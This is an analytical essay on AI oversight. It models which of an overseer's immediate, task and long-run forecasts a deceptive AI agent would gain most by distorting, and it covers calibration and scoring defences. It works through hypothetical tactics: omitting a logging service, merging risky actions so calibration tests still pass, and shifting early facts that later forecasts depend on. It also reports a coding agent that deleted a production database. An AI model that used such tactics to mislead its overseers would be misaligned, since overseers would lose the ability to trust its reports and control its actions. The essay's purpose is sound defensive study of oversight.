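# Which of an overseer's predictions a deceptive system would most want to distort

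## Three kinds of forecast an overseer relies on

In AI safety, an overseer is the person, team or model that approves, rejects or rewards an AI system's actions. During training, the overseer scores the system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. After deployment, the overseer may have to approve an action before the system carries it out. In both settings, the overseer usually has to decide before anyone can see the action's results, so the decision depends on a forecast. A deceptive system can therefore influence the decision by changing what the overseer expects to happen, without changing what the overseer wants.

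Commercial products already work this way. Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for an AI agent that manages servers on the company's Azure cloud, describes a default setting in which the agent investigates a fault, proposes a fix and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In the sample message, the agent proposes restarting an application that is slow because of high memory use, and warns of "brief downtime (30-60 seconds)". That warning is a forecast made by the agent under review. The proposal also implies a second forecast, that the restart will cure the slowness. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then let it act alone on the kinds of fix they consistently approve. Customers who do so are using their past approvals to predict how the agent will behave when nobody is checking.

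An overseer can't always wait to judge a system by its results, because some results arrive too fast and do too much harm. In April 2026, a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the hosting platform let a single command erase both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). To prevent the loss, an overseer would have needed a correct forecast before the command ran.

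### The server example

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers and proposes to replace the software that backs up the company's data and logs what everyone, including the agent, does on the machines. The overseer must approve or reject the proposal, and three different forecasts are relevant to the decision.

| Forecast | What it predicts | In the server example | Comes due |
|---|---|---|---|
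| Immediate | The action's direct effects | Which services the commands stop and which files they overwrite | Within a minute |
| Task | Whether the job succeeds | Whether nightly backups run, a test restore works and logs arrive | Within a week |
| Long-run | What follows after the task is over | Whether the firm is more secure and can still audit the agent | In two years, if at all |

A forecast comes due when someone can compare it with what happened. The horizons differ in their relation to the task, so the times in the table apply only to this example. A drug trial may take years, while a trading program may finish its task in less than a second.

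"If at all" is there for two reasons. First, "more secure" means more secure than the firm would have been with the old system, and nobody will ever observe that alternative. Second, the audit half of the forecast could fail because the new logs are incomplete, and then the records that would reveal the failure would be missing.

The same action can look fine at one time horizon and bad at another. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans out log files, which does no immediate harm but makes later audits impossible. The paper also reports that an agent setting up a software project changed the version of the Python programming language used by the whole machine. The change looked like a harmless upgrade and got the project's code running, but it broke other services that depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could require reinstalling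 the system. A check that considered only the machine's current state and the proposed command would probably have approved the change.

Chen and colleagues divide forecasts into only two kinds, short-term and long-term, and their long-term forecast is largely about whether an action helps or hinders the task. Splitting that category is useful for studying deception. An overseer learns within a week whether the migration worked, early enough to reverse it or to trust the agent less next time, but can't check the two-year forecast in time to do either.

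### Who makes the forecast, and where the system can reach it

The overseer may forecast alone, by reading the proposed commands and drawing on experience. More often, the overseer also uses the system's own explanations, as in Microsoft's sample message. In a third arrangement, a separate model makes the forecast. *SafePred* gives a language model the state of the screen, the candidate action, a set of safety rules, the recent steps and the agent's current plan. The model writes a short-term and a long-term forecast before the action runs. If none of the candidate actions passes, the agent has to revise its proposal.

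In every arrangement the system under oversight has some way to influence the result. There are three main routes:

- **The facts it reports.** The server agent is the one reading the disks and error messages. If it reports that the old backups failed their last three restore tests, even an overseer who ignores its advice will start from that claim.
- **The arguments it gives.** The agent can explain why the new log format will make audits easier. An overseer who lacks the time or the expertise to work this out independently may simply adopt the conclusion.
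- **The instruments that measure results.** Logs, test suites, dashboards and cameras supply the facts for the next forecast and also settle the last one. In the server example the agent is asking permission to replace such an instrument.

A separate forecaster prevents some of this, though less than one might expect. The *SafePred* forecaster still reads a plan that the acting agent wrote. Chen and colleagues also assume an agent without malice, one that errs through poor reasoning or because an attacker has planted instructions in its surroundings. They did not design the forecaster to handle an agent that tries to mislead it.

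Separate forecasters also make many mistakes on their own. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven forecasting models over recorded agent runs to predict whether an action one or more steps ahead would be risky. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because a forecaster can score well by labelling every action safe when most actions are. The tests covered at most six actions ahead, which is still within the task. They therefore provide no direct evidence about two-year forecasts, though they give little reason to expect those to be better.

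An optimistic forecast can also do harm by ending the search for problems. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks.

### What counts as deception

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that this is too broad, since a white object that looks red under a coloured light would count as a deceiver. The traditional, narrower definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim. On his version, someone who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades a traveller that it is has deceived the traveller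 if the bridge is unsafe. Carson's version suits forecasts well, because a system could assure its overseer that a migration will succeed without having any view on whether it will.

Francis Ward and colleagues turned this into a definition for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, a system S deceives a target T about a proposition when three conditions hold:

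1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition is true.

Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It causes an outcome intentionally if it chose one course over another to get that outcome. The test is whether the agent would have been content with the other course if the outcome had been guaranteed either way.

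*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) analyses a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type (retreating, if it is weak). In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending, whereas retreating would bring an attack and only 1 point. If it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would retreat instead and get 3 points. So it defends to prevent the attack by making the opponent falsely believe it is strong, and all three conditions hold even though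 it makes no statement.

Suppose the server agent leads the overseer to expect that the new logs will capture everything it does, when they will actually miss one class of commands that the agent plans to use for work it wants to hide. Suppose also that it would have described the logs accurately if approval had been certain. This meets the definition of deception, even if every sentence in the proposal was true and the agent only emphasized how many more events the new system records per second.

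The definition of deception needs to be extended for forecasts, because most forecasts are probabilities and a probability is rarely flatly false. The natural reading is that a system deceives about a forecast when it intentionally moves the overseer's probability away from the one it acts on. For example, a system deceives the overseer if it plans around a 60% chance of losing the audit trail but intentionally leads the overseer to believe the chance is 5%. A badly calibrated system, whose stated probabilities do not match how often things happen, can be far off without deceiving anyone.

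### Honest error, and flattery learned in training

The PocketOS deletion was an honest error by this standard. The agent badly misjudged the immediate effects of its command, but the reports describe a misinterpreted task and contain no sign that anyone's false belief served the agent's goals.

Flattery is harder to classify, and explaining it requires some background on training. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. When nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, developers base the reward on human ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. People rate or compare samples of the system's output. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they train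 the system to produce output that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure rewards output that people approve of, and people can approve of output that fails at the task. The paper describes a case in which people trained a simulated robot hand using flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object because it appeared to be grasping the object from that angle.

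Rating advice or a plan involves making a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an answer's usefulness depends on its real-world consequences, which the rater has to predict, and that the answer itself can influence the prediction.

If raters prefer agreeable answers, training will produce agreeable answers, which researchers call sycophancy. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) classes this as non-strategic because the behaviour looks deceptive but may involve no intent and no awareness of the situation. One way to distinguish it from strategic deception is to ask whether the falsehood depends on what the system gains from it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) imagines a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to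 admit to the trade. It trades and conceals a quarter of the time, but nothing in it favours concealment. One can therefore compare a system's tendency to deny a trade it made, which protects the profit, with its tendency to confess to a trade it never made, which protects nothing. If it leans towards the first and not the second, that is evidence that misleading benefits it and that the benefit is shaping its answers. For the server agent, the equivalent test is whether it becomes more optimistic about the logs when approval depends on them.

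Some researchers would drop the distinction. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects: a signal leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to benefit. Sycophancy counts as deception under this definition. The definition is useful because nobody has to establish intent, and an overseer who approves a bad migration is no better off if the cause was flattery. Duan and colleagues agree that both kinds leave developers acting on false beliefs, but they treat the strategic kind as more dangerous because a goal-directed system may adapt to avoid detection.

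A strategic system can compare the overseer's forecasts, leave alone the ones that someone will check, and distort the others. A flatterer makes no such comparison, but training may partly have the same effect, because it most reinforces the distortions that raise ratings most. The choice of target is therefore worth studying even for someone who doubts that present systems scheme.

### Two questions for the overseer

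Which of the three forecasts a deceptive system would most want to distort depends on both how much the forecast affects the overseer's decision and how easily the system can shift it. Nobody can check the two-year forecast in time, but an overseer who knows this may give it little weight, in which case the system gains little by distorting it. The immediate forecast can get a proposal rejected at once, but a false one is exposed within a minute. The model of leverage gives an exact way to combine the two factors.

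The overseer must also decide how much weight to give each horizon. An overseer who ignored the long run could not be misled by false promises about it, but would also approve the agent that deletes the logs, because the harm from that comes later.

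## What makes a forecast worth distorting

A lie about a forecast helps a deceptive system only if it changes what the overseer does. Suppose approving the server agent's proposal is worth +10 to the overseer if the new software is harmless and −100 if it leads to disaster, while rejecting it is worth 0. If the probability of disaster is p, approval is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p on average. This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%, so the overseer should approve below 9% and reject above it.

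Suppose the honest estimate of the risk is 20%. Approval is then worth −12, and the overseer should reject the proposal. If the agent persuades the overseer that the risk is only 8%, approval appears to be worth +1.2 and the proposal goes through. But if the honest estimate is already 8%, the overseer would approve anyway, so the agent would risk exposure for no gain by persuading the overseer that it is 1%. The size of the lie matters less than whether it moves the estimate across the 9% line, and a lie that lowered the estimate from 10% to 8% would also get the proposal approved.

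### The value of information

An overseer can measure how much a forecast matters by its value of information, which is how much a decision's average result improves when the overseer learns the answer before deciding. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits the first definition of the term to Howard in 1966.

At a prior risk of 5%, an overseer with no further information approves and gets 4.5 on average. An overseer with perfect information would approve only the 95% of cases that are harmless, for an average of 9.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5, which is the 5% chance of disaster times the loss of 100 that the overseer would avoid. The value rises to a peak of about 9 when the prior risk is at the 9% line, where approving and rejecting are equally good on average, and then falls. At 20%, for example, it is 8, because the overseer would otherwise reject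 and miss a gain of 10 in the 80% of cases that are harmless.

A forecast can be informative and still have no value to an overseer if it doesn't change the overseer's decision. Suppose a test gives a warning for 30% of disastrous changes and 20% of harmless ones. A warning then raises the risk of disaster from a prior of 5% to about 7%. If the overseer would approve the change with or without the warning, a deceiver has no reason to tamper with the test.

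A better test can be worth tampering with. Suppose it gives a warning before 80% of disasters and only 10% of harmless changes, and the prior risk of disaster is 20%. Without the test, the overseer rejects everything and gets 0. With it, the overseer approves whenever there is no warning and gets 3.2 on average. If the agent can suppress the warnings without the overseer knowing, the overseer sees no warning for any proposal, estimates the risk at about 5% each time, and approves them all. Its average is then −12, which is worse than the 0 it would get without the test.

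### The leverage formula

Most decisions draw on several forecasts, so a deceiver has to compare them. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2024) studies a similar problem with credit scores, asking how much a consumer would distort each feature that goes into the score. For example, a consumer can spread spending over several cards, which lowers the share of available credit in use and improves the score without making default any less likely.

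Suppose the overseer gives each forecast a mark in points, with higher marks for better prospects, then multiplies each mark by a weight w and adds up the results. The system wants a high total. Shifting one forecast by d points causes the system a loss of d²/(2δ), where δ is the forecast's distortability, so a higher δ means a smaller loss. The loss includes the effort of making the lie convincing and the expected penalty if someone exposes it. Doubling the size of the lie quadruples the loss.

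The best lie follows in three steps:

1. A shift of d raises the score by wd, so the system's net gain is wd − d²/(2δ).
2. One more point of distortion would add w to the score and d/δ to the cost. The system should stop when these are equal, at d = wδ.
3. A shift of wδ moves the score by w × wδ, or w²δ.

This last quantity is the forecast's leverage. After subtracting the penalty for distortion, the deceiver's net gain is half the leverage, or w²δ/2, so ranking forecasts by leverage also ranks them by net gain. The weight is squared because a more heavily weighted forecast is worth distorting further, and each point of distortion counts for more. Doubling a forecast's weight therefore quadruples its leverage, while doubling its distortability only doubles the leverage.

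The table works through two sets of weights, which are illustrative rather than measured. The long-run forecast has the highest δ because it resolves too late for anyone to check it before deciding.

| Forecast | δ | First weights | Best shift | Leverage | Second weights | Best shift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Task | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
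| Long-run | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

With the first weights, the long-run forecast has about eleven times the leverage of the task forecast. With the second, the task forecast becomes the best target, even though it is four times harder to shift. For these values of δ, the best target changes when the long-run weight falls below half the task weight. Under the second weights, the system still shifts the long-run forecast more, by 0.8 points against 0.5, so the most distorted forecast may not be the one that misleads the overseer most. An overseer can therefore change which forecast is the best target by changing the weights, but lowering a forecast's weight also means ignoring some of what it gets right.

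Ball also considers how much the sender cares about the decision. A system that values each point of score ten times as highly will behave as if every δ were ten times larger. It will distort everything more, but its ranking of targets will stay the same.

An overseer who expects distortion can correct for some of it. If every system had the same known δ, the overseer could predict the shift and subtract it, and Ball shows that no information would be lost. The correction is less accurate when δ varies and the overseer can't tell which systems have a high one. Suppose half of all systems never distort the long-run forecast (δ = 0) and the other half do so easily (δ = 8). At a weight of 0.5, the second group shifts the forecast by 4 points. The overseer can't tell the groups apart, so it subtracts the average shift, 2 points, from every forecast. The result is 2 points too low for honest systems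 and 2 points too high for dishonest ones. These errors come from not knowing how much each system exaggerates, so a forecast with a high but well-known δ may do less damage than one whose δ is uncertain.

### One early fact, several forecasts

The formula treats the three forecasts as separate, but overseers base later forecasts partly on earlier ones. In the server example, suppose the installation will stop forty services and the agent lists only thirty-nine, omitting a small program that records the commands run by scheduled jobs. The overseer's immediate forecast is almost entirely correct. But the overseer infers from the list that all the recording programs will keep running, and so expects the firm to be able to audit the agent in two years. This omission causes a large error in the long-run forecast, even though the agent made no claim about the long run.

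An early fact like this has its own weight plus a share of the weight of every forecast that depends on it. If a one-point shift in the immediate forecast also moves the long-run forecast by k points, the immediate forecast's effective weight is its own weight plus k times the long-run weight. With k = 5 and the first set of weights, that is 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.7. The leverage of the immediate forecast then rises from 0.008 to 2.7² × 0.2 ≈ 1.46, which is more than the 1.0 from distorting the long-run forecast directly. With the second set of weights, it rises to about 0.34, again the highest of the three.

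Lying indirectly can also take less effort. If the system argues directly for a two-point error in the long-run forecast, it needs 0.5 units of effort. It can create the same error by shifting the immediate forecast by only 0.4 points, which takes 0.4 units, even though a shift of the same size takes twenty times as much effort in the immediate forecast as in the long-run one.

The result depends on k. With k = 1 and the first weights, the immediate forecast would have a leverage of only about 0.1, and it becomes the best target only when k exceeds about 4. The task forecast can influence the long-run forecast in the same way. For instance, a restore test that appears to succeed could convince an overseer that the backups will be sound for years. Because the task forecast is easier to distort, it would become a better target than the long-run forecast itself once k exceeds 1.4.

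There is evidence that people manipulate judgments by falsifying the inputs. Colombia used a poverty score, calculated from interviews about housing, education and other circumstances, to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million people and found widespread signs of cheating, mostly in the interview answers. In most cases the formula had been applied correctly to the recorded answers, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the cheating.

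An overseer should therefore check the facts that several forecasts depend on, even when those facts seem to matter little on their own. Comparing the agent's list with the services actually running would take a minute, and doing so before approving the change would also protect the two-year forecast.

### Incentives to control a forecast

Everitt and colleagues give a more general way to tell whether a system has a reason to influence something. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and the utility it tries to maximise. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

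The formal test for an instrumental control incentive starts with an agent that is acting optimally. The test changes one variable, X, to what it would have been under some other decision, and leaves the decision's other effects alone. The agent has the incentive on X if this changes its expected utility for every optimal way of acting. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

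One example is a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system therefore has a reason to influence those opinions, perhaps by choosing posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

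In the server example, a path leads from the agent's report through each of the overseer's three forecasts to approval, so the diagram allows a control incentive on all of them. The two parts of the definition correspond to the two parts of leverage, since a forecast is useful to control if it has weight and possible to control if its δ is above zero. The agent might also benefit if the overseer had never had a bad experience with a similar product. But the agent can't change the past, so that experience has value of control but creates no control incentive.

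The diagram can't rank the three forecasts. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives. A path also shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the path exists when the agent considers lowering an 8% risk estimate to 1%, even though the lie would gain it nothing. Leverage allows the comparison, but it requires assumptions about costs and weights that a diagram doesn't need.

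An agent may have an incentive to distort the long-run forecast and still report honestly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which depends on whether optimal behaviour would benefit from controlling a variable, from intention, which depends on why the agent chose its behaviour. An agent may also change a forecast without gaining from it. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects out of their definition, while *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of influence that includes them. The broader notion is safer for an overseer who wants to know which forecasts might be wrong, though the narrower one better predicts where a deceiver would concentrate its effort.

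Everitt and colleagues also assume a single decision-maker, but in oversight both the system and the overseer make choices. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the causal framework to several agents and describes extending incentive concepts to that setting as an important next step.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses control incentives to analyse a training method that credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The paper proves that a system trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater expect good consequences, so the overseer's forecast remains a target.

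### Other cost curves

The leverage formula assumes that the penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size. The first small distortion then carries almost no penalty, so a deceiver distorts every forecast that has any weight.

The best field evidence on how hard different measures are to manipulate comes from people. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded their phone use, like the apps lenders there use to set credit limits. In some weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent. Each extra cent of incentive led to about 24.5 more texts, but only about 0.5 more people called during working hours. Participants also found it harder to change complicated measures, such as the variability of their call lengths, than simple ones,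 such as the average length.

These results suggest that δ differs greatly between the inputs to a decision. It also seems to differ between people, since those at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th. Variation of this kind stops an overseer from simply subtracting the expected shift. The experiment doesn't establish that costs are quadratic, because Björkegren and colleagues assumed this when they estimated the costs.

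Other assumptions can change the answer. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) analyses applicants who face linear costs, so that each extra point of distortion costs the same as the last. The applicant then puts all the effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, so the weight now counts only once.

Suppose that, in the example, a one-point shift still costs 2.5 for the immediate forecast, 0.5 for the task forecast and 0.125 for the long-run forecast, but further points cost no more than the first. With the second set of weights, the ratios of weight to cost are 0.12, 1.0 and 1.6, so the long-run forecast remains the best target. With quadratic costs, the task forecast had replaced it. Lowering the long-run weight therefore protects an overseer less if the cost of a lie doesn't rise disproportionately with its size. That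 may well be true of long-run forecasts, since an overseer who can't check a two-year prediction may be little better at catching a large exaggeration than a small one.

A third possibility is that even the smallest lie has a noticeable downside for the liar. *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2025) models a regime that tries to discourage an attack by inflating the information its opponents receive. If the marginal cost of manipulation starts at zero, as it does with quadratic costs, manipulation always helps more regimes survive. Otherwise, only regimes near collapse manipulate, and in some cases this doesn't change which of them survive.

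Adding a linear penalty of 0.25 per point to the quadratic penalty changes the best shift to (w − 0.25)δ, and the system leaves any forecast with a weight below 0.25 alone. With the second set of weights, it would no longer distort the long-run forecast, despite that forecast's δ of 4. An overseer could impose such a penalty on immediate forecasts by penalising every discrepancy, however small, between the agent's report and the machine's own records. Imposing one on a two-year forecast would be much harder because there are no records yet.

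### Yes-or-no decisions

In Ball's model, the sender benefits from every extra point of score. An overseer who must approve or reject uses a threshold instead, as in the example with the 9% line. Hu and colleagues show that an applicant who knows the threshold manipulates only if doing so turns a rejection into an approval and the approval is worth the effort or expense.

Welfare programmes provide good evidence for this. In Colombia, urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover found that once local officials knew the formula, unusually many families scored at or just below 47. They also found groups of families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and 97% of these suspicious families scored below 47.

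Georgia has a similar programme in which benefits fall in steps as a household's score rises. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found that about 10% of households just below a score of 65,000 had asked for a reassessment. Just above that score, where benefits drop sharply, the figure was 20 percentage points higher. There was no such jump at the programme's other cut-offs, or in reassessments that the welfare agency initiated. Honest grievances alone wouldn't explain why requests clustered at the score where a reassessment was worth the most, though some households may have had them.

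The ranking of forecasts by leverage survives this change. Suppose a proposal falls G points short of approval, and the system tries to close the gap with the smallest total penalty, where penalties are quadratic. It still shifts each forecast in proportion to wδ, so the share of the gap each forecast closes is proportional to its leverage. With the first set of weights, the long-run forecast closes 91% of the gap. With the second, the task forecast closes 58% and the long-run forecast 37%.

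The size of the gap, G, affects whether the system lies at all. Closing it carries a penalty of at least G² divided by twice the total leverage. For a gap of one point, that is about 0.46 with the first set of weights and 1.17 with the second, so a system that values approval at 1 would deceive the first overseer but not the second. For a gap of two points, the penalties are four times higher, and it would deceive neither. Close decisions are therefore the most exposed to deception, and they are also the ones where information is worth most.

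A system that isn't sure where the threshold lies, or how the overseer will read its report, has a reason to distort over a wider range, because each extra point slightly improves its chances, especially when the decision is close. *Equilibrium Persuasion* (Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda, 2015) studies a similar case, in which the receiver sees the sender's signal with some random error and must accept or reject. Senders near the threshold exaggerate most, so signals bunch just above it. The receiver knows this and sets the threshold accordingly, yet still accepts more senders than if manipulation were impossible. This is because a signal seen exactly at the threshold is more likely to have come from the large group just above it than from the smaller group below, which gives the receiver good reason to accept. The result assumes, among other things, that the senders' true quality is evenly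 spread, but it suggests that allowing for exaggeration may not fully protect an overseer who can only approve or reject.

### What the system knows about the weights

Finally, the formula assumes that the deceiver knows how much each forecast counts. In Colombia, for example, the bunching at 47 appeared only after officials learned the scoring formula, sometime after July 1997. In the programme's early years, many people believed that an interview alone would qualify them, and local politicians held more interviews around elections.

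In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure directly. They offered participants money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and varied how much they revealed about how the app guessed. Disclosing a standard prediction rule reduced its performance by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a rule the researchers had designed to account for manipulation.

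Keeping the weights secret protects the overseer only if it leads the system to conclude that lying isn't worthwhile. A system that is wrong about the weights can still do harm. Suppose the overseer uses the second set of weights while the system believes it faces the first. The system puts most of its effort into distorting the long-run forecast, which now has little weight, and its net gain falls from 0.21 to 0.01. Yet the score moves by 0.56, more than the 0.43 it would have moved if the system had known the true weights. The system tells a bigger lie than is worth its effort, which leaves the overseer further from the truth.

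Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because an agent that sees which of its proposals pass can work out roughly what its overseer cares about.

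## Forecasts that can be checked against what happened

An overseer can check an immediate forecast within a minute and a task forecast within a week, so it can keep a record of how both turn out. If the server agent puts the risk of an outage at 20% and an outage follows, the agent may have misjudged the risk or just been unlucky. Over hundreds of actions the luck averages out, and the overseer can check whether outages followed about a fifth of the 20% forecasts.

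That comparison is the calibration test. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study a forecaster who wants to influence a decision-maker and must keep passing this test to be believed. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the forecaster passes after T forecasts if

Σ (N_f / T) × |r_f − f| ≤ ε

The sum runs over every probability f that the forecaster has used. N_f is the number of times the forecaster used it, r_f is the share of those times on which the event happened, and ε is the tolerance. In words, the overseer takes the gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, averages the gaps according to how often each probability came up, and requires the average to be small. (Jain and Perchet use a slightly different measure of distance, which also covers events with more than two outcomes.)

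Their example is a place where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Three forecasters give the chance of rain over ten days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
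| Vague | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the truthful forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained on four days out of five, and when it gave 20%, it rained on one out of five. When the vague forecaster gave 60%, it rained on three days out of five, and when it gave 40%, it rained on two out of five. Both sets of forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, so both have an error of zero. When the extreme forecaster gave 100%, it rained on four days out of five, and when it gave 0%, it rained on one out of five. Its forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.2, so it fails the test at a tolerance of 0.1.

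### Merging safe and dangerous actions

The vague forecaster passes while telling people less than it knows, and Jain and Perchet work out exactly how much it can withhold. An informed forecaster can group occasions with different true probabilities and announce the group's average. For example, if the true chance is 80% on two-thirds of days and 20% on the rest, it can say 60% every day, because ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60. This merging produces a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful forecasts. Jain and Perchet prove that the forecasts that can pass in the long run are exactly the mean-preserving contractions. The forecasts can therefore be vaguer than the true probabilities but never sharper, and their overall average has to be right.

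The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the pattern of events is stable over time. It also assumes that the decision-maker takes every forecast at face value as long as the forecaster's record passes, and that the forecaster faces a large penalty for failing.

Suppose the server agent proposes 1,000 actions. Half carry a 5% risk of an outage, half carry a 45% risk, and the agent knows which are which. The overseer approves any action with a reported risk of 20% or less. If the agent reports honestly, the overseer approves 500 actions, and about 25 of them cause an outage.

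A deceptive agent reports a 20% chance of an outage for all 500 safe actions and 300 of the dangerous ones, and 45% for the remaining 200. The 800 actions reported at 20% cause about 25 + 135 = 160 outages, a rate of 20%. The agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but approvals have risen from 50% to 80% and outages from 25 to 160.

Suppose an action is worth +1 when it works and −4 when it causes an outage, so the overseer breaks even at a 20% chance of an outage. With honest forecasts, the overseer gets 475 − 100 = 375 from its approvals. With merged forecasts, it gets 640 − 640 = 0, so the forecasts are worth no more to it than rejecting every proposal unread.

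The test does stop cruder lies. If the agent reported 5% for everything, outages would follow 25% of those reports, and the overseer would soon see the mismatch in the record. The test also stops the agent from getting all 1,000 actions approved, but only because their average risk of 25% is above the threshold. If the dangerous actions had carried a 35% risk, the average would have been 20%, and the agent could have passed the test and had every action approved by reporting 20% each time.

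Any test also needs some tolerance, because honest forecasters miss by chance. Over 64 honest forecasts of 20%, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by 5 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A tolerance of 5 points would let the server agent report 20% for all 1,000 actions, when the true average is 25%. Even a tolerance of 1 point would let it raise approvals from 80% to 84%.

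Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how a self-interested forecaster would use a small permitted error. In their basic case, the forecaster's best plan is to keep forecasts in the middle of the range exactly calibrated while making the lowest ones too low and the highest ones too high. An overseer worried about understated risks should therefore begin by checking the actions reported as safest.

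### Scoring each forecast

A scoring rule gives each forecast its own score, while the calibration test is applied to groups of forecasts. The best-known rule is the Brier score, or squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an outage counted as 1 and no outage as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if there is no outage and 0.64 if there is one.

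If the true risk is p and the agent reports g, its expected score is

p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g² = p(1 − p) + (g − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the truth, and it is zero only when g = p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) gives the proof for any number of outcomes.

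In the server example, the honest agent's average squared error is 0.1475, halfway between 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.45 × 0.55. Merging raises it to 0.1775. But the overseer sees only the second number, and an honest agent that couldn't tell those 300 dangerous actions from the safe ones would have sent the same forecasts and earned the same score. The score exposes the trick only if the overseer knows how sharp the forecasts could have been. (Both figures also assume that someone finds out how the rejected actions would have turned out.)

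An overseer can also use the score as an incentive by deducting s from the system's reward for each unit of squared error. A misreport of size d then lowers the reward by sd² on average. This is the quadratic penalty from the leverage formula, with δ = 1/(2s). The overseer can therefore choose the distortability δ of forecasts that can be checked, and doubling s halves it.

However, a quadratic penalty is weak against small lies. Reporting a 45% risk as 20% incurs a penalty of 0.0625s, so a system that values an approval at 1 would stop doing this once s exceeded 16. Reporting a 22% risk as 20% incurs a penalty of only 0.0004s, so s would have to exceed 2,500 to deter it.

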